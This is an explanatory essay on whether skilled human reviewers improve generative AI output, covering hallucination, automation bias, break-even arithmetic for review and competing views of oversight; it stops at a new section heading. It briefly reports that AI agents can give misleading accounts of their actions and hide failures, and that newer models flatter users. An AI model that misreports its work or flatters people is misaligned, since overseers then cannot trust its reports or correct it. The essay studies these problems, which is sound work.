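# Critical-thinking skills and human review of generative AI: whether oversight by skilled staff improves the output

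## What human review of AI output is and how its value is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request. The systems in most offices, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on large language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use them to draft reports, summarise files, write software and suggest diagnoses. Some of the output is wrong, so many organisations use human review, in which a person checks the output and can accept, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it.

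Employers, regulators and educators often say that critical thinking is more valuable when AI produces the drafts, because someone must judge them. This claim combines two separate ideas, that better thinkers make better reviewers and that reviewed work is better than unreviewed work, and either could be true without the other.

### The errors that reviewers look for

The best-known error is the invented fact or source, called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations largely to how developers train and grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so developers who select for high scores also select for guessing.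 Training on human approval may add to the problem, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

Stanford researchers found that the newest models now rarely invent references but flatter users more than earlier models did, according to a Russian press report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Other errors remain, including omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to catch because there is no sentence to check. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers about cancer research papers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted more than any other model tested.

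A model can also reason badly from accurate facts. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of models working through medical cases. Typically, the model stopped gathering information too early or stuck with its first diagnosis. It rarely invented information. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B.

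A model may even state a rule correctly and then misapply it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports this in poker-playing agents. In one hand, the agent wrote out a rule and figures that called for a raise, then declined to raise because the hand had only "marginal strength". Models can also get easy questions wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%.

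These errors are hard to see because the prose around them is good. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a standard psychological model of persuasion, in which readers either weigh content with effort or rely on superficial cues such as fluency and an authoritative tone. Generative AI supplies those cues whether or not the content is sound. It also hides most of the premises and steps that a critical reader would normally inspect. Specialists can miss these errors too. When ten experts assessed AI answers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), no more than three mentioned any particular type of hallucination unprompted, and one found a false citation only because it garbled the expert's own name.

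Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Cognitive surrender, a term from the researchers Shaw and Nave, means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Cognitive surrender can be harmless if the answer is correct, whereas automation bias always involves an error that the person could have noticed.

### Critical thinking, expertise and skill with AI

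Critical thinking means judging claims by evidence and reasoning before accepting them. The philosopher Robert Ennis (2011), in *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, defines it more broadly as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". By either definition it is both an ability and a habit, and people can have one without much of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* cites results from almost 8,000 students in the United States whose scores on a skills test and a questionnaire on dispositions correlated only weakly. This matters for review because a reviewer who could spot a bad inference may still not look for one.

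Psychologists measure critical thinking with reasoning tests such as the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, the Cornell tests, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test and the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment. Test-takers draw inferences, find assumptions and weigh arguments. Some of these tasks are close to a reviewer's job. For example, 24 of the 76 items on one Cornell test concern the credibility of statements. Critics object that the tests are based on disputed ideas of critical thinking and leave out skills needed for real academic tasks.

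The Cognitive Reflection Test, introduced by Frederick (2005) in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, is much shorter. Its three items measure the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Reviewing AI output is similar because a fluent draft also gives the reviewer a ready answer, which they may or may not stop to question.

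*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) brought together defenders and critics of the cognitive reflection test to examine whether it measures only mathematical ability, as some psychologists have argued. Among 4,407 participants, an eight-item version of the test predicted success on trick questions that needed no mathematics better than eight ordinary mathematics problems of similar difficulty did, though the mathematics problems better predicted numeracy. When participants were told which reflection items they had got wrong and allowed to try again, their average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so many of the original errors came from not stopping to check.

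Researchers use questionnaires to measure the habit of thinking critically. The need for cognition scale measures how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. The usual version has 18 items, and *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) cut it to six. Lau and colleagues built a 13-item scale specifically for AI use, which covers whether people verify output, want to learn how the models work, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. These questionnaires all depend on people describing themselves honestly and accurately, and respondents can usually tell which answer looks best.

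None of these tests measures domain expertise, which is knowledge of the field the output is for, such as tax law or radiology. How much critical thinking depends on domain expertise is an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* recounts educational theorist John McPeck's argument that there are no general thinking skills, because thinking is always about some subject. His critics replied that writing is always about some subject too, yet teachers can teach general writing skills. Both sides accept that a person needs background knowledge to think critically about a topic. On McPeck's view, a sharp generalist would be close to useless at reviewing a specialist draft.

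Skill in using AI is partly distinct from skill in working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated each person's ability separately in the two conditions. The two abilities overlapped, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from ability when working alone. This distinction matters for the claim about value, which in economic terms is that critical thinking is a complement to AI, a skill worth more when AI is available than when it is not. A skill that helps people equally with and without AI is not a complement.

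### Three comparisons

A study of people and AI can measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with AI. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is stricter and requires the person with AI to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference between augmentation and synergy with one set of experiments. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with help from an AI, which was right 73% of the time by itself. This is a large augmentation, but the AI alone was still more accurate than people using it. In a bird-identification task with an equally accurate AI, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which is synergy because the combination did better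 than either the people or the AI alone.

Many studies cannot distinguish these situations because they never test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects of generative AI, of which only 171 included a comparison with AI alone. On average, those 171 showed augmentation without synergy. Researchers may have good reason to omit the comparison, since law or safety can rule out full automation regardless of the scores. But a finding that professionals work better with AI than without it is not evidence that their review improved the AI's output.

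### The arithmetic of review

Whether review improves AI output depends on three rates. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects and puts right. The wrong-correction rate, *w*, is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer makes wrong. Errors that survive review make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all outputs, and the reviewer adds new errors amounting to (1 − *e*)*w*. The error rate after review is therefore

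*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber those it adds, (1 − *e*)*w*. Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even point: review helps only when

*e* > *w*/(*c* + *w*).

Take 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs. These figures are illustrative, not measurements.

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Put right | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
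|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 11.1% | 111 | 44 | 44 | 111 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | about 48 | about 78 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 50 | about 56 |

A reviewer with the same catch rate and wrong-correction rate can remove a fifth of a poor model's errors but multiply the errors of a very good one. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is about 11%. As models improve, the wrong-correction rate has the larger effect on the result because there are more correct outputs to spoil. With an AI error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 40%, review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about four correct outputs in a thousand.

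The formula compares reviewed output with the AI's unreviewed output. If the reviewer working alone would get 15% of the cases wrong, the 5% row, with an error rate of nearly 8% after review, still counts as augmentation.

Real data can behave this way. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tabulate decisions by radiologists who read knee scans with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was wrong in 306 of 1,548 decisions, or 20%. The radiologists' final decisions put 203 of those errors right, an impressive catch rate of 66%. They also replaced 249 of the AI's 1,242 correct readings with wrong ones, which makes a wrong-correction rate of 20%. On those rates break-even is 23%, just above the AI's actual error rate, and accuracy duly fell from 80% to 77%. The radiologists alone had scored 76%. (They had given their own diagnosis before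 they saw the AI's, so this was not review of the usual kind, and prior commitment may have made them readier to overrule it.)

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of a review's value, and a detection rate is a worse one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors but seldom revised their own ratings. Reviewers can also reject too much. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), where the reviewers were AI models, a model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer but did not significantly improve accuracy. It also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct.

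Similar accuracy between reviewers and the model does not guarantee that review will improve the output either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three unaided people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions relevant to the oversight of AI. The panels were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the model was right and the panels wrong on 15.5%. Always replacing the model's answer with the panel's would have lowered accuracy by nearly three points, even though the model was wrong on more than a third of the questions. Someone who could always tell which answer to trust would have gained almost 13 points over the model alone, so a good reviewer needs this ability more than accuracy as such.

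### Harm, time and quality

The formula gives every error equal weight, although some errors do more harm than others. Of the 93 reasoning errors in the clinical test described above, 27 were low severity and ten were high severity. If the errors a reviewer catches do ten times as much damage as those the reviewer introduces, break-even in the illustrative case drops from 11% to about 1.2%. A hospital could sensibly keep a review step that increases the total number of errors, provided that it reliably removes the dangerous ones. The hospital would need evidence of this beyond a simple count of errors.

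Review also takes time, often most of the time AI was supposed to save. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reports that once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, the speedup for GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Even if every draft were perfect, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

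Lijo also derives an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed one adds ten hours of work later, that rate is about 0.85%. This is far below the 11% in the worked example, partly because Lijo assumes that a reviewer may miss errors but never makes a correct draft wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that a model has reached this level takes 352 audited drafts without a single error.

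A person's catch rate and wrong-correction rate can also change. Both tend to rise when the reviewer is suspicious of the draft and fall when the reviewer trusts it. In a small experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Human reviewers can also change more slowly through deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. A catch rate measured this year may therefore not hold for staff who have spent five years approving drafts.

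Finally, a reviewer may improve work that was not wrong. The formula suits tasks with a right answer, such as reading a scan or choosing among fixed options, and about 85% of the effects in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues came from decision tasks of that sort. Much office work has no single right answer. An editor can shorten an accurate memo, put the main point first and cut a paragraph that would have annoyed the client. Because the memo had no errors before or after the edit, a study that counts only errors would find no benefit from the editor's time.

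## Four positions on skilled review

Most people who argue about human review agree that AI makes mistakes and that a reliable reviewer would be worth having, but they disagree about what actual reviewers achieve. Economists who study AI, along with many employers and educators, think skilled judgement becomes more valuable as AI makes drafts easy to produce. The policy scholar Ben Green and the writer Cory Doctorow regard the reviewer as a weak safeguard who often gets the blame. Others expect review to lose its value once models are more accurate than the people checking them. Some researchers who study how people work with computers think how the work is arranged matters more than who does it.

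### Judgement as the scarce input

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb set out the economic theory in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018) and several related papers. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They define prediction as using available information to fill in missing information, so a diagnosis counts as a prediction even though it concerns the present. A decision also requires judgement, which they define as working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. When an input becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and whatever they need alongside it becomes more valuable.

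In a made-up case, a publisher receives a manuscript that is equally likely to appeal to students or to specialists. Publishing it would earn £10,000 if the readers are students and lose £12,000 if they are specialists. Prediction here means knowing who the readers will be, and judgement means knowing what each readership is worth. With judgement alone, the publisher works out that the book would lose £1,000 on average and turns it down, earning nothing. With prediction alone, the publisher knows who would buy the book but not whether selling to them would be profitable, and again turns it down. With both, the publisher accepts the book only when students will read it and earns £5,000 on average. Judgement therefore adds an average of £5,000 when the publisher also has prediction, but nothing otherwise.

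The three economists make a narrower claim than many people who use their argument. In their model, prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult, and much depends on whether better prediction allows a firm to automate the whole decision. In a related paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they conclude that better prediction raises the return on some kinds of judgement and lowers it on others. They also consider an AI that learns to predict people's judgements, at which point judgement starts to become less scarce too.

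The theory also doesn't fully match the popular claim about review, because judgement in the economists' sense concerns what matters, whereas a reviewer spends much of the time on what is true. Whether a cited case exists or a scan shows a tumour is, in their terms, a question of prediction, the input that is getting cheaper. The theory therefore gives more direct support to an editor who decides that a memo should open with a project's cost than to one who checks that the cost is right. Extending it to error-checking also requires assuming that AI can produce drafts cheaply but cannot check them as cheaply.

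Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, build that premise into a mathematical model of a firm. Junior workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to experts, whose time is expensive. The firm can adopt an AI that covers a certain range of tasks and makes errors at a certain rate, and whose output takes people time to check and correct. The model's results depend mainly on the assumptions that people without domain expertise can't tell the AI's errors from its correct output, and that workers can verify output only within their own area of knowledge.

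Whether skill becomes more or less valuable then depends on how the firm uses the AI. If the AI does the junior workers' tasks and they check the results, the firm does best by hiring fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because a junior who can't settle a problem has to take it to an expert. If the AI instead helps juniors solve problems they couldn't solve alone, the firm can hire juniors who know less. Giving AI to the experts also reduces how much juniors need to know, because the experts' help then costs the firm less.

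Xu and colleagues connect their model to research showing that, after 2022, early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment in the same occupations held steady or rose. Firms may want fewer and better checkers, but it is equally possible that they have less junior work to hand out, so the figures do not establish that employers are paying for the ability to review. Also, the skill in the model is domain expertise. A firm that used the model to guide hiring for tax work, for example, would look for people who know tax law and might care very little how they score on a test of general critical thinking.

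### What a complement requires

The claim that critical thinking becomes more valuable with AI requires that more skilled people gain more from using it. Let *f*(*s*) be the performance of a person with skill *s* working without AI, and *g*(*s*) the same person's performance with AI. Skill complements AI if the gain, *g*(*s*) − *f*(*s*), rises with *s*. If the gain falls as *s* rises, AI partly substitutes for the skill. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

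| Pattern | Less skilled person, alone → with AI | More skilled person, alone → with AI | Gap between them, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is a complement | 40 → 50 | 60 → 80 | 20 → 30 |
| Skill is worth the same | 40 → 55 | 60 → 75 | 20 → 20 |
| AI partly replaces skill | 40 → 65 | 60 → 75 | 20 → 10 |

The more skilled person gets better results with AI in every row, so a study finding that good thinkers do best with AI fits all three patterns. Only comparing how much more and less skilled people gain from AI can distinguish the patterns. Even that comparison can mislead if the test is too easy, because someone who scores 95 out of 100 alone can gain at most five points, however well they use the AI.

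Several well-known studies point to the bottom row. As Xu and colleagues note in their review of earlier research, Noy and Zhang (2023) and Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI particularly benefited workers who had initially performed worse. The likely reason is that the model can supply something that weak writers lack and strong writers already have.

A defender of the judgement argument can reply that these studies ranked people by how well they did the task, while the skill gaining value is the ability to judge the result. The distinction is reasonable because writing a good letter and spotting the flaw in someone else's are different abilities. But people who are good at a task are often good at judging it too, so the finding is still some evidence against the argument. To answer it, defenders need to measure judgement separately and show that people with better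 judgement gain more from AI.

### Employers, educators and the law

Employers have largely accepted the argument. IBM, which sells AI systems and advice on using them, surveyed 1,500 chief human resources officers and 8,800 employees worldwide. *AI makes critical thinking a workforce priority* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 71% of the officers named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output as the workforce's most essential skill. Only 29% of employees ranked judgement as important. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the two groups were much closer on another item, with 57% of officers and 49% of employees putting critical thinking and problem framing among the most important skills.

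Educators make a similar case. NCFE, a British education charity that awards vocational qualifications, called in September 2026 for employers to develop critical thinking alongside technical AI skills. Gray Mytton, who works on new forms of assessment there, said in Onrec's *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it* (2026) that "Workers need to be able to challenge what AI gives them". The same article cites official figures that give a reason for concern. About 35% of British businesses with at least ten employees use AI, up from around 12% in late 2023, but only 11% of businesses of that size say that most of their staff have had AI training. NCFE had just launched two qualifications in workplace AI, so it stands to gain if employers agree. Its statement and IBM's survey are good evidence of what employers and educators want, but neither measures whether people with these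 skills improve AI output.

European law goes further and makes oversight a duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, but most everyday office drafting falls outside the category. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, summarises Article 26(2) as requiring organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

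The oversight duty does not yet apply. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and these sections include Article 14. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

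Article 14 is better evidence of what legislators think oversight should achieve than of what it does achieve, though supporters of review sometimes cite it as though it settled the question. The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but a person who knows about the bias can still show it, for example when tired and facing a backlog.

### The reviewer as a weak safeguard

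Green (2021) objects that policies requiring human oversight rest on the unproven assumption that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. Second, because the policies are based on the assumption that they can, officials feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with their problems. When one of these algorithms harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

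On this account, a nominal check can be worse than no check. An agency that proposed to let an algorithm alone decide benefit claims would have to defend the algorithm's accuracy in public. If it adds an official who approves each decision, the same algorithm looks much less alarming, even if the official approves everything. The harm comes from what the check allows the agency to do, so simply counting errors before and after review does not measure it.

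Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would allow human review where somebody has shown that it works, but rule out the common practice of adding a reviewer and assuming that the review works.

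His survey predates the spread of generative AI and concerns tools such as risk scores, so its lessons carry over imperfectly. A reviewer of AI-written text often has more ways to check it. For example, a lawyer can look up a citation, while an official who sees a risk score of seven out of ten cannot look up the right answer. But a twenty-page draft contains far more to check than a single score, and Green's concern about time pressure applies to both. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his comment to the *Financial Times* that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

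To explain the tight schedule, Doctorow asks who chose it. In automation theory, a "centaur" is a person who gets help from a machine, and a "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine and has to keep up with it. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, he applied the distinction to an imaginary hospital with ten radiologists, who together cost $3 million a year and each read 100 X-rays a day. He would welcome an AI that left all ten in place and, a couple of times a day, flagged an image for one of them to recheck. He expects vendors instead to sell AI as a way for the hospital to dismiss nine radiologists, save $2.7 million in salaries, and leave the tenth to approve the AI's reports.

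If the number of X-rays stayed the same, that radiologist would have 1,000 to review each day. An eight-hour day would allow about 29 seconds for each image, compared with nearly five minutes before. When the AI misses a tumour and a patient dies, the hospital blames the radiologist. Doctorow borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for someone in this role, whose job is to take the blame for decisions they did not really control.

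Doctorow gives a real example in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*. In 2025 the publisher Hearst distributed a summer reading guide that recommended books a chatbot had made up. The freelance writer whose name was on the list apologised. A journalist at 404 Media then noticed that the same writer was almost the only author of the whole 64-page supplement. The journalist had once worked on similar lists at a magazine, where three interns wrote them under an experienced editor, with support from a fact-checking department. Doctorow admits that nobody knows whether the writer's employer told him to use AI, but argues that one person could not have produced that much without it or properly checked what it wrote.

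The examples rest on an argument about cost. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), Doctorow reasons that a radiologist who reviews an AI's work properly should spend as long on each X-ray as before, and only then see whether the AI agrees. This may improve care, but it saves no labour, and investors have funded AI because they expect it to save labour. Doctorow concludes that employers who have paid for AI will cut review time until the savings appear, and that the reviewer will stop being a real check.

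The cost argument's weak point is its premise that proper review takes as long as the original work. This is plausible for an X-ray, because looking for a tumour that the AI missed means reading the whole image again, but it fails in a case Doctorow himself describes. To find something he had heard on a podcast, he had an AI model transcribe 30 hours of audio, searched the text, and played the recording at the right moment to confirm the quotation. Checking took a tiny fraction of the time needed to listen to everything. The cost argument is therefore stronger when a reviewer must look for omissions than when they can compare each claim with a source.

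IBM's survey lends some support to the point about blame. Gibson reports that 43% of employees said the blame falls on them when something goes wrong with AI, and 41% of personnel chiefs believed employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding it. These are perceptions, but a reviewer who expects trouble for overruling the AI has a reason not to, even if their critical thinking is good.

### Better models and weaker reviewers

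Green and Doctorow think that most review is bad. Another position is that review may be good now but will lose its value. The security specialist Daniel Miessler argues this in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*. He extends Doctorow's example by describing a delivery driver who first drives a car, then supervises a mostly automated one, then gives an automated car a little help, and finally is no longer there. On this view, the reverse centaur is a stage on the way to full automation, so making supervisors more effective improves a job that will disappear.

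The strongest argument for this position is that a better model leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The radiologists in the knee-scan study by Campagner and colleagues slightly worsened the output of an AI that was wrong 20% of the time. If they had caught the same share of errors and wrongly changed the same share of correct readings with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, about 21% of the final readings would have been wrong, roughly four times as many as without their review.

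The reviewers would probably have overruled a better AI less often, and so caught fewer of its errors. The errors a better model still makes are also likely to be difficult ones, which the reviewers may get wrong too. Green made a related point about government algorithms before generative AI was common, arguing that policies often call for people to oversee systems that predict better than they do.

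Radiologists reasonably reply that being worse than an AI on average doesn't mean being worse on every case. In an article in Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that detects 95% of the nodules on chest scans, while radiologists detect 90%. He argues that the radiologists would still add something, because they would find some of the 5% that the AI missed.

The number of missed nodules radiologists would find depends on whether they and the AI miss the same ones. Suppose the AI misses 50 of 1,000 nodules. If the radiologists' misses are unrelated to the AI's, they will find 90% of those 50, leaving five undetected. If the nodules that are too hard for the AI are also too hard for the radiologists, they will find none. Langlotz's argument requires only that the overlap is incomplete, which seems likely because a person and a program work so differently.

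It also requires the radiologists to leave the other 950 alone. If they went by their own reading whenever they disagreed with the AI, they would find only 90%, the same as without it. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of a radiology technology company, asked in Smithsonian Magazine how anyone can get a radiologist who disagrees with the AI to give way whenever the AI is right, and only then. Langlotz shows that a weaker reviewer has something to add, but the two percentages don't show whether the reviewer can add it without also overruling the AI when it is right.

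Another version of the argument is that developers will train AI to do what people want so reliably that nobody will need to watch it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reply that no one has yet demonstrated this and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that perfect behaviour may be impossible in principle when different users want incompatible things. Their reply works better against this version than against Miessler's, because a reviewer who is no longer needed to check whether a model has read the scan correctly can still be needed to check whether it pursues the right goal.

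People could also still be needed for judgement, in the economists' sense, after they are no longer needed to check for errors. A publisher whose AI always predicts correctly who will buy a book must still decide what kind of publisher to be. If models take over fact-checking while people still choose the aims, judgement could gain value and human review could lose it in the same office, so both positions could be right.

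### The arrangement of the work

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, take a different position, which concerns AI agents. These systems carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. The three argue that current agents make effective oversight very hard for anyone, skilled or not, and that developers and employers have left users to cope with the consequences.

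They argue first that a user who wants an agent to complete a task must also follow its plan, approve its actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what might go wrong. The relevant information is scattered through long passages of machine-written reasoning, tool settings and messages between parts of the system, and the agent produces it faster than anyone can read. The software also keeps interrupting with permission prompts, and people stop reading them after seeing enough of them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

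Checking the finished product does not solve the problem, because an agent acts before it reports. If it deletes the wrong folder while producing an excellent summary, a reviewer who reads only the summary will miss the error. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures. Even a skilled critical thinker who receives a false account lacks the evidence needed to judge the work.

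They then describe how poor oversight could make the systems themselves worse. Developers often use people's approval as a signal when they train and evaluate AI. A tired user approves quickly, especially when the agent's explanation is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, even if no one intends it, and these make careful review even less likely. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the authors do not measure it in a working system.

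In a second process, which they summarize as "Oversight degrades the overseer", people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it. They trace the idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that operators of automated plants lose practice at the tasks they must perform when the automation fails. If they are right, hiring skilled reviewers is at best a temporary solution.

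Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of fixing this. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the AI's, group related actions so that a person can assess them together, and require real verification before an agent takes a step with serious consequences. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, remove output targets that penalize careful checking, and ensure that reviewers do not benefit personally from approving the work. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The main advantage of these measures over telling people to be careful is that several would still work when a reviewer stops paying attention.

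The authors acknowledge some of the drawbacks. Monitoring how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data for other purposes. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. The authors devised some of the proposed measures themselves, so the list is better read as proposals to test than as proven remedies.

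Mitchell and colleagues also propose assigning reviewers who have the expertise to evaluate the output and training them to recognise likely errors. They disagree with the personnel chiefs in IBM's survey about how much skill can achieve by itself. An employer who thinks judgement is what is lacking will look for better people, while Mitchell and colleagues would first ask whether the existing reviewers can see what they are supposed to judge.

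Critics might say that users will adapt, just as they learned to treat search results with some caution. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This argument is convincing for agents with access to live systems, but less so for a chatbot's two-page draft, because nothing happens until the reader decides to use the draft.

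*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, suggests that reviewing output is only one part of overseeing an agent. It distinguishes three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering the agent as it works. Passi and Singh focus on the moment when the agent's actions begin to diverge from what the user wanted. A person who steers the agent at that moment prevents an error that a later reviewer might never find.

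There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies in which people verify artificial tasks. This weakens the case for every position, especially the one about how real work is organised. In IBM's survey, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI where personnel chiefs at least shared responsibility for choosing which decisions people should lead, compared with 43% where the personnel department had only an advisory role. This suggests that organisation may matter, but better-run companies may differ in many other ways, and employees who feel safe overruling an AI may not do so correctly.

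Doctorow also thinks that the same tool can help or harm depending on the conditions of work, but he cares most about who has the power to set those conditions. He trusts radiologists to use AI well if they decide how to use it, and expects little from a better interface if the hospital still has one person doing the work of ten. Good design and good intentions also leave a problem of incentives. The economists Bastani and Cachon have modelled how hard it is to pay people to keep checking a system that is rarely wrong.

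### Where the positions part

These positions lead to different expectations, but their proponents seldom state predictions that an experiment could test. The table therefore sets out what each position implies.

| Position | With more skilled reviewers | As models improve | With better procedures and the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement gains value | The gain from AI rises with skill | Skilled judgement is worth more, until AI can take over the whole decision | Some improvement, most of it among skilled people |
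| Reviewers are a weak safeguard | Catch rates stay low even among experts | Reviewers pay less attention and miss more of the remaining errors | Little improvement unless workloads and responsibility change too |
| Review loses its value | Skill helps only where the reviewer knows something the model does not | Review stops improving the output and then begins to harm it | The decline comes later but still comes |
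| The arrangement decides | Skill makes little difference where people cannot see what the AI did | Oversight becomes harder as AI does more between checks | Large improvement |

The first column needs two kinds of evidence. One is evidence on whether people who think more critically gain more from AI than others do, which requires testing people with and without it. The other is evidence on how many errors reviewers catch and whether domain expertise raises that number. High catch rates among experts would weaken Green's position, but not his point about blame.

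Evidence on the second column must compare reviewed output with the AI's unreviewed output, preferably for models of different strengths. The model's date matters most here, because a reviewer who improved a 2023 model's output may have nothing to add to a 2026 model's. Miessler's position implies that change.

The useful experiments for the third column keep the same people and change the procedure, the incentives or the tools. If such changes raise the share of errors that reviewers catch by more than the usual difference between a strong and a weak reviewer, an employer with a limited budget should spend it on the workflow before recruitment. Deskilling over time would count against any plan that depends on staff keeping their skills.

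## Whether stronger critical thinkers get better results from AI

There is fair evidence that stronger critical thinkers reject more of AI's wrong answers, but much less evidence that AI improves their work more than it improves other people's. Most of the evidence is correlational, comparing measures of how people think with how well they did with AI. Careful thinkers may also be better educated or more confident, and such differences could produce the same correlation.

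### Rejecting wrong answers

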